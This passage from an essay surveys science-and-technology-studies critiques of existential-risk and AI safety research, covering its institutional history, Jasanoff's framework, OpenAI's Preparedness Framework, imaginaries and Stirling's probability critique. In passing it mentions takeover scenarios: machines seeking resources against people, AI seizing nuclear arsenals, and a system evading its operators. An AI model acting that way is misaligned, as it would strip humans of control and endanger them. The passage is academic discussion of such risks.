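# Science and technology studies critiques of existential-risk and AI risk expertise

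## Existential-risk research, AI safety and science and technology studies

Existential-risk research is the academic study of events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. AI safety is research aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Science and technology studies (STS) is the social-scientific study of how people produce and use scientific knowledge, technologies and expert authority. Existential-risk and AI safety researchers are a natural subject for STS because they estimate dangers that nobody has yet seen and advise governments about them. STS scholars and some critics within existential-risk research object to the researchers' probability estimates, their closed community and the small role they give the public.

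### From Bostrom's paper to the Oxford and Cambridge centres

Scientists warned of human extinction long before the subject became a field of study. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they were worried about the consequences of their work, and in the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled the "nuclear winter" that soot from burning cities might cause. SJ Beard and Emile Torres tell this history in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). The earlier warnings mostly concerned one danger at a time. Beard and Torres date the unified field to a paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, that grouped all the dangers into one category.

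In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that they would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because of the second half of that definition, a disaster that most people survive can qualify if humanity never regains its prospects. A world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

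Bostrom used "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate. He therefore counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk, because some physicists on the project had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and the people involved did not yet know that this was impossible. AI had a modest place in the paper. "Badly programmed superintelligence", meaning a machine that is far cleverer than people and has goals that lead it to destroy them, came fourth in a rough ranking of sudden extinctions, behind misused nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

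Beard and Torres trace this outlook to two moral views. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that most increases total well-being, so creating more happy people counts as a gain. Transhumanism holds that humanity should use technology to surpass its biological limits. Together, these views make extinction terrible mainly because it would prevent a vast and splendid future. Beard and Torres point out that neither view is widely shared, and they think this has limited what the early researchers studied and who would work with them.

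Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving member, wrote its history after it closed, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warns that his account is not unbiased. According to Sandberg, the institute began with three salaried researchers besides its director and spent much of its early effort on the ethics of human enhancement. A conference and a book on global catastrophic risks, both in 2008, brought the scattered researchers together. The institute later grew to about 40 staff, helped by grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that shared its aims. Relations with the university then worsened, and Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

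Cambridge's counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dates from 2012. Its founders, according to its *About us* page, were the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in 2015. Cambridge became one home of what Beard and Torres describe as a third wave of the field. Their first wave is Bostrom's. The second came with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in such choices. Third-wave researchers are less interested in how good the future might be. They study food supplies, political institutions and other systems whose failure could turn a local shock into a global disaster, and many of them come from ecology, disaster studies or public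 policy. The field therefore has internal critics, and a valid criticism of Bostrom's paper may not apply to much of the later work.

### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety grew in large part out of a chapter in a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter, on AI, kept expanding until it became a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. The Oxford institute meanwhile hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Its members formalized arguments already circulating in a small community that included Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Sandberg does not claim that the Oxford institute invented the subject. One argument is that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Another is that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources,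 and could therefore come into conflict with people.

Many AI practitioners doubted that this work contained any real science. Partly in response, the Oxford researchers began publishing at mainstream AI conferences, and in 2015 the Cambridge centre helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter, signed by thousands, supporting research on safe and beneficial AI. Much of AI safety now consists of experiments on existing systems. Researchers test them for dangerous abilities, trace the computations inside them, and look for ways to supervise systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute fairly pointed out that leading AI companies and government agencies had taken up topics once confined to the margins of a single philosophy department.

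AI ethics is the research community that concentrates on harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and the abuse of workers. It is visibly separate from AI safety, but the separation is hard to justify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start by defining AI safety as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, a definition many safety researchers would accept. It would cover work on biased algorithms, breaches of privacy, misinformation and the use of artists' work without consent. In practice, safety researchers often treat these topics as marginal and describe their own goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to end this division. They also explain that it matters because a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whose research gets funded and whom politicians invite as experts, all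 of which are common subjects of STS research.

### What science and technology studies does

In an interview with Horgan in *We Should All Be Science Critics*, Sheila Jasanoff, who founded STS programmes at Cornell and Harvard, divides the field into two currents. Some scholars study how researchers establish facts, judge good work and end disputes. Others study science in society, and ask who assesses a risk, who regulates the research and who is accountable for the damage.

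During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, officials changed their advice on face masks. An epidemiologist would want to know whether masks slow infection, but an STS scholar would ask what evidence officials thought good enough to act on, and why the public took the change calmly in one country and as a betrayal in another. Jasanoff compared mask-wearing in 16 nations and told the podcast Social Science Bites (2022) that only in the United States had masks become a test of whether a person was for or against science. The biology of the virus cannot explain that difference. She attributed it partly to people having learned to think of science as a store of permanent facts, so that a revision looked like a failure. "The expert is not an embodiment of scientific fact," she said; an expert is a person with particular qualifications, and one can ask who conferred them and for what.

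Much of STS deliberately leaves aside questions such as whether to wear a mask, for reasons that go back to the Science Studies Unit at Edinburgh in the 1960s. The biologist C. H. Waddington had proposed that science students take courses on science and society, and the university hired three people, including David Bloor, to create them. In 1976 Bloor published four rules for the sociology of knowledge, under the name of the Strong Programme. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, be impartial between true and false ones, explain both with the same kinds of cause, and accept that these rules apply to sociology too.

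The third rule is the symmetry principle. Historians had often explained errors by prejudice or ambition and successes by the facts. Bloor thought both should be explained in the same way. As a reader commented below Nerlich's blog post *Symmetry as false balance?* (2021), there may be life elsewhere in the galaxy, but the truth of that alone would not make anybody believe it. People have to learn how to read evidence and whom to trust, whether they end up right or wrong.

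Nerlich worries that the symmetry principle can become false balance, in which journalists give fringe views as much time as the consensus. Bloor had rejected that reading years before. In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), he says that symmetry means "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. It presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false, and does not make them equally valid. Freedman (2005) likewise describes the Strong Programme as exclusively descriptive, an attempt to explain why people believe what they do. Bloor accepts the label of relativist, meaning someone who denies that any knowledge is absolute, but he rejects the view that anything goes. He thus answers the charge that symmetry makes all beliefs equally good, but not Nerlich's practical complaint that people confused by rival experts need help deciding whom to trust.

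Jasanoff argues that societies form their pictures of how the world is and how it should be together, through the same processes. She calls this co-production in a short essay, *Co-production*. Speaking to the sustainability research network Future Earth for *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’*, she distinguished a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, people with different interests work together to produce knowledge that more of them will accept. In the strong version, they also build a representation of the world they want as they describe the world.

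Bostrom's definition of existential risk is a strong example of mixing fact with aspiration, because nobody can say what would curtail humanity's potential without some view of what humanity ought to become. One of his four classes of disaster, the "shriek", covers futures in which our descendants far surpass us but realise only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Someone who didn't want such descendants would list different disasters. Several STS concepts start from this mixing, including sociotechnical imaginaries, the shared and institutionally backed visions of a future to reach or avoid through technology. Another is technologies of humility, Jasanoff's name for ways of governing that begin from the limits of prediction. The related term "epistemic culture" refers to the habits and tools by which a research community decides what it knows.

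How a claim won authority is a separate question from whether it is true, but the answer to one can bear on the other. A sympathetic foundation paid for much of the Oxford institute's growth, which helps to explain why its ideas spread. The funding has no bearing on whether a machine with bad goals would be dangerous, and readers can examine that argument directly. How a claim won authority matters more when readers have to take an expert's word for it, as with a bare estimate of the chance of extinction. Beard and Torres raise the possibility that researchers have held back criticism of the field for fear of losing resources. If they have, the published estimates come from a filtered group, and everyone has a reason to rely on them less.

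### Missing evidence or different values

An STS critique of a risk assessment can therefore show that the analysts left out something that would change their result, or it can rest on a different judgement of what matters. In the second case, the analysts could accept every fact in the critique without changing their assessment.

A simplified assessment shows where the difference lies. It has a list of possible outcomes, a probability *p* for each, and a weight *w* for how bad each would be; the expected loss is the sum of *p* × *w* over the list. New evidence can add an outcome or move a probability. The weights depend on values. Hence a simple criterion: would a person with the critic's evidence but the other side's values change the estimate or the policy? If so, the critic has found a gap. If the change comes only once the person adopts the critic's values as well, the dispute is about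 values. (If it does not come even then, the critique makes no practical difference.)

Research on volcanic risk has had a clear gap. According to Lara Mani and two colleagues, whose paper is also in the Beard and Hobson anthology, traditional accounts of catastrophic volcanic risk focused on how explosive an eruption would be. They mapped active volcanoes against the world's critical infrastructure and found places where a fairly small eruption could cause global harm because factories or transport routes are concentrated nearby. A total utilitarian and a person who cares only about the living should both revise their estimate of the risk of a global catastrophe. It is less clear whether they should also revise their estimate of the risk of extinction, since humanity might well recover.

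Conversely, people can agree on how much a policy would reduce the risk of extinction and still disagree about whether it is worth adopting. Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion people could yet live if humanity lasts another ten million years. If a policy lowers the chance of imminent extinction by one in a million, it saves 500 million lives in expectation when all those future people are counted, but only 8,000 when the count is limited to the roughly eight billion people now alive. Further study of the hazard will not resolve a disagreement about which people to count.

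Many critiques mix the two. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher in public policy, complains that the field prefers "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and fit neatly into a discipline, to "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and the shortage of fresh water. Part of her argument, as Beard and Torres report it, is about evidence, since slow damage is easy to miss and cuts across the disciplines that might measure it. Bostrom would also want to know if soil loss had a real chance of ending in collapse. But Kuhlemann also holds that extinction would be bad because of the harm to living people, rather than because of the generations who would never exist. On that view, an existential disaster is no longer far worse than an enormous one, so soil erosion becomes a higher priority even if its probability is unchanged.

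Jasanoff's attitude to extinction divides in the same way. She told Horgan that she does not worry much about it, because the species is so prolific and resilient, and that she worries more about humanity "in the moral sense", meaning its empathy, its respect for dignity and its freedom. Resilience is a factual matter, and good evidence for it would lower anyone's estimate of the risk. Her second worry is fairly close to one of Bostrom's, although it looks like a pure difference of values. He counts as an existential disaster a future in which the things we value gradually disappear. Strong co-production poses a difficulty for the criterion here, because the criterion treats the list of outcomes as open to evidence and the weights as a matter of values, when a person's values also affect which outcomes go on the list. Analysts can therefore leave out an outcome that belongs on the list by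 their own standards, and it may take someone with different values to notice.

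## The conceptual critique: who defines the risk and who decides about it

Sheila Jasanoff proposed a way of finding such omissions in *Technologies of Humility* (2003), where she was writing about chemical plants, genetically modified crops and mad cow disease. Later critics of AI risk research ask much the same questions about who decided that this was the danger and who gets a say in what to do about it.

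### Technologies of hubris and technologies of humility

Governments have developed methods of prediction such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling, which Jasanoff calls "technologies of hubris". She thinks they give officials too much confidence, though she does not want to abolish them. Analysts concentrate on what they know how to measure, and a technically skilful analysis looks complete even when it isn't. The value judgements inside it pass for objective findings, so nobody debates them, and people who cannot phrase an objection in the analysts' language struggle to get a hearing. Analysts also tend to accept only criticisms that fit their initial assumptions.

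Better prediction does not solve this problem, because analysts usually improve their methods without changing those assumptions. Toxicologists have refined their tests for decades while assuming that people are exposed to one chemical at a time, and even a very precise test of this kind cannot measure the effects of mixtures. In 1984 a gas leak from an American-designed factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The chemical industry responded by improving its internal accounting and risk communication, but Jasanoff writes that it developed no new method for judging the danger of moving a technology into a very different industrial culture.

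Jasanoff also complains that well-defined, short-term risks get more attention than vague, long-term ones. Existential-risk researchers say the same about governments, but they favor a different remedy. Bostrom and his successors extended numerical methods to the neglected dangers, whereas Jasanoff wants analysts to ask more kinds of question and more people to help answer them.

Her "technologies of humility" are habits of inquiry organised around four topics:

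- **Framing** concerns what people take the problem to be. Someone who believes that violence is genetic may never look for social causes that a government could change.
- **Vulnerability** concerns why the same hazard hurts some people more than others. Analysts usually sort people by physical traits such as age, and overlook their history, where they live and whom they can call on for help.
- **Distribution** concerns who gains and who loses. Jasanoff wants people to ask this at the start of research, since ethics committees often arrive at the end and merely reassure the public.
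- **Learning** concerns how a society interprets its failures. The cause of an accident may look quite different to the people in charge and to those they excluded.

Jasanoff expects public discussion of these topics to produce better deliberation, but she offers little evidence that it will. She admits that even timely participation does not necessarily improve decisions, and that openness can intensify a dispute. In 1998, for example, an American senator secured public access to data from publicly funded research because he wanted the records behind a strict air-pollution standard. She calls her four topics "pebbles thrown into a pond, with untested force". The topics are best used as a checklist for finding what an analysis has left out.

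### Four questions for OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is a good document to try the checklist on. In it, OpenAI commits to testing its models for three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up the improvement of AI itself. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

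Suppose a forecaster had good grounds for estimating a 1% chance per year that an OpenAI model would cause severe harm of this kind. What would Jasanoff's questions add to that estimate?

Asking how the risk is framed shows which harms are left out. If people slowly lost the ability to check what they read, the damage might be enormous without ever being immediate or easy to measure. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers and left it to other policies. The 1% covers only the dangers on that list, so if a slow harm could be as severe as those, leaving it out is a gap by the company's own standards.

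Asking about vulnerability shifts attention from the model to its surroundings. The number of patients who die in a cyberattack on a hospital depends on whether the hospital has backups and whether another hospital is nearby. A good forecaster would account for this, but a reader given only a single figure would not learn that better backups might save more lives than a safer model.

The dollar damage threshold treats rich and poor countries unequally. Many poor countries produce less than $100 billion a year, so the economic ruin of one of them might not count as severe, while a far smaller proportional loss in the United States would. The 1% figure also does not reflect whether the people exposed to the danger are the ones who profit from the model, though whether that matters is a question of values. The dollar threshold is harder to defend under any values, since even a strict utilitarian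 counts well-being rather than money.

An internal advisory group at OpenAI reviews the evidence, the company's leaders decide what to learn from it, and a board committee oversees them. If a model helped an attacker, OpenAI might conclude that a filter had failed, while an outsider might conclude that the company had released the model too early. The forecaster could raise the estimate from 1% to 2% after the attack without settling who was right.

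AI safety researchers can fairly reply that they already learn from incidents. Volunteers and researchers have gathered reports of harm in the public AI Incident Database since 2020, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. This answers the charge that nobody is keeping track, but it is a weaker answer to Jasanoff, because the chemical industry also learned a good deal from Bhopal. She would ask whether an incident can change the list of dangers, and whether anyone outside the company can insist on that change.

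### Safety on whose terms?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised the same issue in the journal *Science*. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they observed that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Money and attention were thus determining the research agenda. Lazar and Nelson considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of AI.

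The word "only" is too strong, since a filter that stops a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen removes some danger whatever the institutions are like. But the hospital example supports a more modest version of their claim, that technical tests of a model cannot by themselves establish how much harm it will do.

People also mean different things by "safety". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with a California bill aimed mainly at mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang also recalls a speech around the British AI safety summit of November 2023 in which Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked whether deepfake photographs were not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens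 her with them. Harris was disputing the priority given to extinction risk rather than estimates of its size, which is a disagreement about values.

Many AI safety researchers have accepted the broader approach. Later that month, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford between AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), who include the AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, then published a joint *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. They found significant overlap in the outcomes that the different groups want, but agreement among researchers does not give any of them a vote on a company's framework.

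Lalitha Sundaram, who works on existential risk at Cambridge, thinks governance should start with the scientists themselves. Her *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023) defines governance as the way technologies are "shaped and steered", which includes training, professional norms and funding as well as law. She thinks that people who see only a choice between strict control from above and leaving scientists alone overlook most of the available means. Her best evidence comes from interviews with amateur biologists, whom some existential-risk researchers feared might create plagues. Many community laboratories interview applicants, require people to work in groups and enforce a code of ethics. Sundaram notes that members have a strong incentive to be seen behaving well, and her interviews cannot reveal much about people who avoid such laboratories. Still, they are evidence against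 the view that the field is ungoverned.

She recommends teaching existential risk in science degrees and helping doctoral students who have ethical doubts about work that their supervisors control. But relying on a research culture is difficult because its members also decide how to frame the risks. In 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, to set rules for recombining DNA. They left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda.

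*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts how Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a review board of citizens, scientists and officials in 1976. The board met in public twice a week through the autumn, and residents called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal rules. The city passed its ordinance in February 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. At least in this one city, outsiders added precautions without driving the research away.

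### Extinction as a sociotechnical imaginary

Scientists, companies and officials often choose a frame because of a future they already have in mind. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009 for the forms of social life that a nation imagines and builds into its technological projects. They compared the United States, where officials presented the state as containing a dangerous technology, with South Korea, where officials presented it as using nuclear power to develop the nation.

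Jasanoff later extended the idea to companies, professions and social movements. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles, gives her 2015 definition as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". People who share such a vision believe that science and technology can bring about a certain social order, and that this order will in turn help science and technology thrive. Nobody in the field desires extinction, but Jasanoff also allowed for "resistance against the undesirable", a phrase that CASTAC (2024), a group of anthropologists of technology, quotes from her 2015 book.

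According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, an individual's vision becomes an imaginary only if other people take it up and start working to realise it. Bostrom's 2002 paper therefore did not amount to one. Stephen Hilgartner's term "vanguard vision", for what a small elite promotes before the wider society accepts it, fits the early field better. Fear of AI became a stronger candidate for an imaginary once companies and governments began to organise work around it.

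Several authors now apply the idea to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) takes up a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". It reads the remark not as a prediction but as a moral warrant that presents a firm as acting for humanity. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument about warnings of extinction, calling them "sociotechnical fictions" that help to justify leaving control of AGI to a few people. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) is more even-handed, and so closer to Bloor's symmetry principle. It compares manifestos by people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics of AI's present harms, and treats all three groups as having imaginaries.

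Calling these statements imaginaries raises questions that calling them forecasts does not. A forecast states an outcome, perhaps with a date and a probability, and one can wait to see whether it comes true. A scholar of imaginaries asks who would be in charge in the imagined future, and what people are doing now because they expect it. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that such visions become self-reinforcing because investments require returns and promises must be fulfilled. This is useful knowledge about politics, and it would hold even if the forecast were wrong. But *The Compulsory Imaginary* goes too far in denying that Altman's remark is a prediction. The remark is both a moral warrant and a prediction that could turn out to be false.

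The label also cannot separate a sound forecast from an unsound one. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and a few colleagues warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and by 1942 the American government had organised a vast secret project to build one. In 1921 a Californian police officer, John Larson, introduced an improved polygraph, and newspapers and police chiefs embraced the idea of a machine that detects lies. By 1983 American employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year. Both visions were collectively held, backed by institutions and publicly performed. The bomb worked, but government reviewers found only limited evidence that the polygraph could detect lies. The symmetry principle requires scholars to explain the success of both visions in the same way, so we should not expect the label to show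 which one was sound.

Some critics treat the origins of a fear as evidence against it. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces fears about superintelligence to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry, but these origins do not make the fears false. Grba also argues that there is no reason to think software built to pursue a fixed goal would invent the idea of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. This objection is better because it addresses whether the fears are justified, but it misses the argument that a machine might seek resources as a means to almost any goal, even if domination were not its ultimate purpose.

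### How would it happen?

Jasanoff made this more direct kind of objection in April 2024, on the podcast reported in the Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: Is AI friend or foe?* She said that after decades of studying risk, she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is". People linked AI to extinction without explaining how one would lead to the other. She asked whether they imagined AI systems seizing nuclear arsenals or people losing the capacity to think. The promises made for AI, she said, were much more specific. Ryan Calo, a law professor writing in Undark in 2023, had similarly asked how the signatories of a one-sentence warning about extinction thought extinction would happen.

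This criticism was fair to the one-sentence warning and much press coverage, but less fair to the research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already asked how AI could lead to human extinction, and argued that systems well short of human-level intelligence might be enough. Two widely discussed works of 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are even more explicit. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects their conclusions by examining a causal chain in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and then pursues goals that are lethal to people. Critics can examine each step in this way only if someone has set the steps out. However, a detailed scenario is not necessarily probable, and the detail may make readers find it more convincing than they should.

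Jasanoff's complaint is also in tension with her earlier work. In 2003 she criticised analysts for neglecting dangers that are hard to specify, and demanding a definite path to extinction could lead to the same neglect. Martin Wattenberg, a computer scientist on the podcast, gave the example of steam engines. People worried from the start that they would explode, and many did, but people could hardly have foreseen that industrialisation would lead to nuclear weapons and damage to the ozone layer. He concluded that society should watch AI closely and build the equivalent of a car's dashboard. Jasanoff agreed, but asked who would be responsible for the monitoring, since societies habitually invest in accelerators and neglect the brakes. Her point is stronger in this form, because a society can fund monitoring without knowing exactly what will go wrong.

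### *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised existential-risk research from inside the field, while working at the Oxford and Cambridge centres respectively. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the risks the field aims to reduce. They published a further version as a book chapter in 2024.

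Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, the framework on which Bostrom founded the field. It combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism with strong longtermism, the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future. This combination affects what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's later definition treats a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without reaching technological maturity, the approach would still put their future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

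Like Beard and Torres, Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share these values. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view can be correct, but they argue that a small group should not build its own values into an analysis on which everybody's survival may depend.

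Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, tried to avoid the problem by defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's "longterm potential" and leaving for later the question of what that potential is. Humanity would first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether our potential is safe without some idea of what it is. Their objection seems right for stagnation or dystopia, but much less so for extinction, which would end nearly every future that anybody wants.

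Cremer and Kemp propose studying the causes of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. A utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism could then use the same estimate of the chance of human extinction. The proposal is sensible, but Jasanoff's account of co-production suggests that the separation cannot be complete, because values also influence which causes researchers think to study. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and ask researchers to state their assumptions.

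Cremer and Kemp's most original argument concerns "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do serious harm. Bostrom has claimed that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more, in expectation, than saving a billion lives. Anyone who accepts that can justify almost any measure. In a 2019 paper he described compulsory "freedom tags", with cameras and microphones that would track everyone, as a possible safeguard in a world where an individual could destroy civilisation. Sundaram points out that Bostrom also set out the drawbacks of such a system and conceded that it might not be desirable overall. Cremer and Kemp worry that an aspiring autocrat would ignore those caveats.

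Some historical evidence supports them. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that American journals had begun to withhold papers on nuclear fission and took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible. Soviet spies got past the American military's controls during the war, and afterwards officials used the secrecy rules to silence critics. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments had used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. This evidence is weaker, because a government may use such powers when a disaster is already going badly.

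By Bostrom's own definition, a permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. A total utilitarian therefore has to weigh the chance of creating one against the benefit of any surveillance scheme, and an analysis that leaves this out is incomplete. The further objection that constant surveillance is wrong even if it works depends on values. But Cremer and Kemp do not estimate how much risk such responses create, and they expressly decline to compare the techno-utopian approach with the alternatives. They ask why researchers so rarely consider simply banning dangerous technologies, and cite a 1976 treaty against weather warfare that seems to have curtailed research. However, a worldwide ban on some kinds of AI would need inspectors and penalties, which could also be misused.

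Cremer and Kemp mainly propose making the field more democratic. They want it to be more varied, and they want citizens to deliberate on and approve its policy recommendations, for instance through citizens' assemblies. They argue that this is fairer, because the public will bear the risk. They also expect a diverse group to judge more accurately than a uniform group of experts. For this they rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones.

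The obvious reply is that a vote cannot settle a technical fact, such as whether a machine can evade its operators. Hong and Page's result does not remove this difficulty, because it assumes that all the problem-solvers agree on what makes one answer better than another, whereas Cremer and Kemp want democracy because people disagree about which futures are good. Cremer and Kemp also mention, without endorsing it, the common complaint that citizens are far too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If the complaint is justified, a public veto also has drawbacks.

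The reply does not weaken the argument from fairness. Engineers have no special authority over how large a chance of extinction to accept, or in exchange for what, because that is not a technical question. Citizens could set a limit of, say, one in a million, but they would still need someone to tell them whether a given AI system exceeds it.

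## Can existential catastrophe be given a probability?

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, doubts that experts can always supply the probability such a limit requires. In his 2010 *Nature* article *Keep It Complex*, he accepts probabilities for road accidents, airline safety and familiar diseases, but objects when advisers also use them for dangers that have no comparable record or that people cannot agree how to describe.

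### Stirling's four states of knowledge

Stirling asks whether analysts have good grounds for their list of possible outcomes, and whether they have good grounds for the likelihood of each. The answers produce a four-cell table, and he calls all four cells together "incertitude". The examples here are about AI.

| | Outcomes agreed and well defined | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods known** | **Risk.** A company has measured how often its transcription software mishears a word in thousands of similar recordings. | **Ambiguity.** AI systems will almost certainly take over many decisions from officials. People disagree about whether that would be better government or a loss of control. |
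| **Likelihoods not known** | **Uncertainty.** Terrorists might use an AI model to make a virus that kills a million people. Everyone knows what that would mean, but there are no past cases to count. | **Ignorance.** AI might cause a kind of harm that nobody has thought of yet. |

The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure. Ignorance is easiest to recognise afterwards. For example, chemists long regarded the gases in refrigerators and spray cans as harmless because they hardly react with anything, so a risk assessment from that time would not have mentioned the ozone layer.

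Ambiguity is the least familiar of the four. Stirling points out that a regulator can ask whether a product is safe, whether it is the safest option, or whether it is worse than what we have now, and that the answers may differ. He also cites rational choice theory, under which people who frame a problem differently are not guaranteed to reach a single best answer. Suppose three advisers rank releasing an AI model, delaying it and banning it. The first prefers release, then delay, then a ban. The second prefers delay, then a ban, then release. The third prefers a ban, then release, then delay. Two of the three prefer release to delay, two prefer delay to a ban, and two prefer a ban to release, so whatever the government chooses, a majority of the advisers would prefer something else. More accurate probabilities would not help unless they changed an adviser's ranking.

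Stirling explains in the blog post *Politics in the language of uncertainty* that the cells describe states of knowledge rather than features of the world. A danger can therefore move from one cell to another as people learn more about it. If criminals began using AI models to make viruses every year, insurers would eventually have enough cases to estimate a probability.

### Why institutions prefer a single number

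Stirling argues that institutions treat all four states as if they were risk. His best evidence is a comparison of 63 studies that estimated the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of the studies gave a tiny margin of error or none, but results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude. A minister could have used them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies as "science-based".

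Stirling thinks the causes are largely political. A single number makes a decision look scientific and gives officials something to blame if the decision goes wrong. He recalls committees on toxic substances that spent hours negotiating one interpretation when they could have recorded why their members disagreed. In 1999, with money from Unilever, he and his colleagues mapped how leading science advisers would rank the options for genetically modified crops under different assumptions. Civil servants told him that such maps would be "absolutely no use" to policymakers, but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, was pleased to have them. This is a single anecdote, and Stirling helped make the maps. His stronger example is the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which reports its members' contrasting recommendations and their reasons and is still able to set a rate.

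Estimates of the danger from AI vary as widely as those in the energy studies. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which organises prediction contests, collected several. They ranged from a 0.0005% chance of extinction by 2120 to Toby Ord's 10%, which is 20,000 times as large. The two figures are not fully comparable, since Ord was estimating existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone. Listing figures for different outcomes in one table illustrates Stirling's point about ambiguity.

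His account of the motives fits this field less well. He mostly describes officials and companies who want a reassuring number so that business can continue as usual, and a 10% chance of catastrophe is not reassuring. But such a figure does make a speculative danger look like something researchers have measured.

### Carlsmith's six premises

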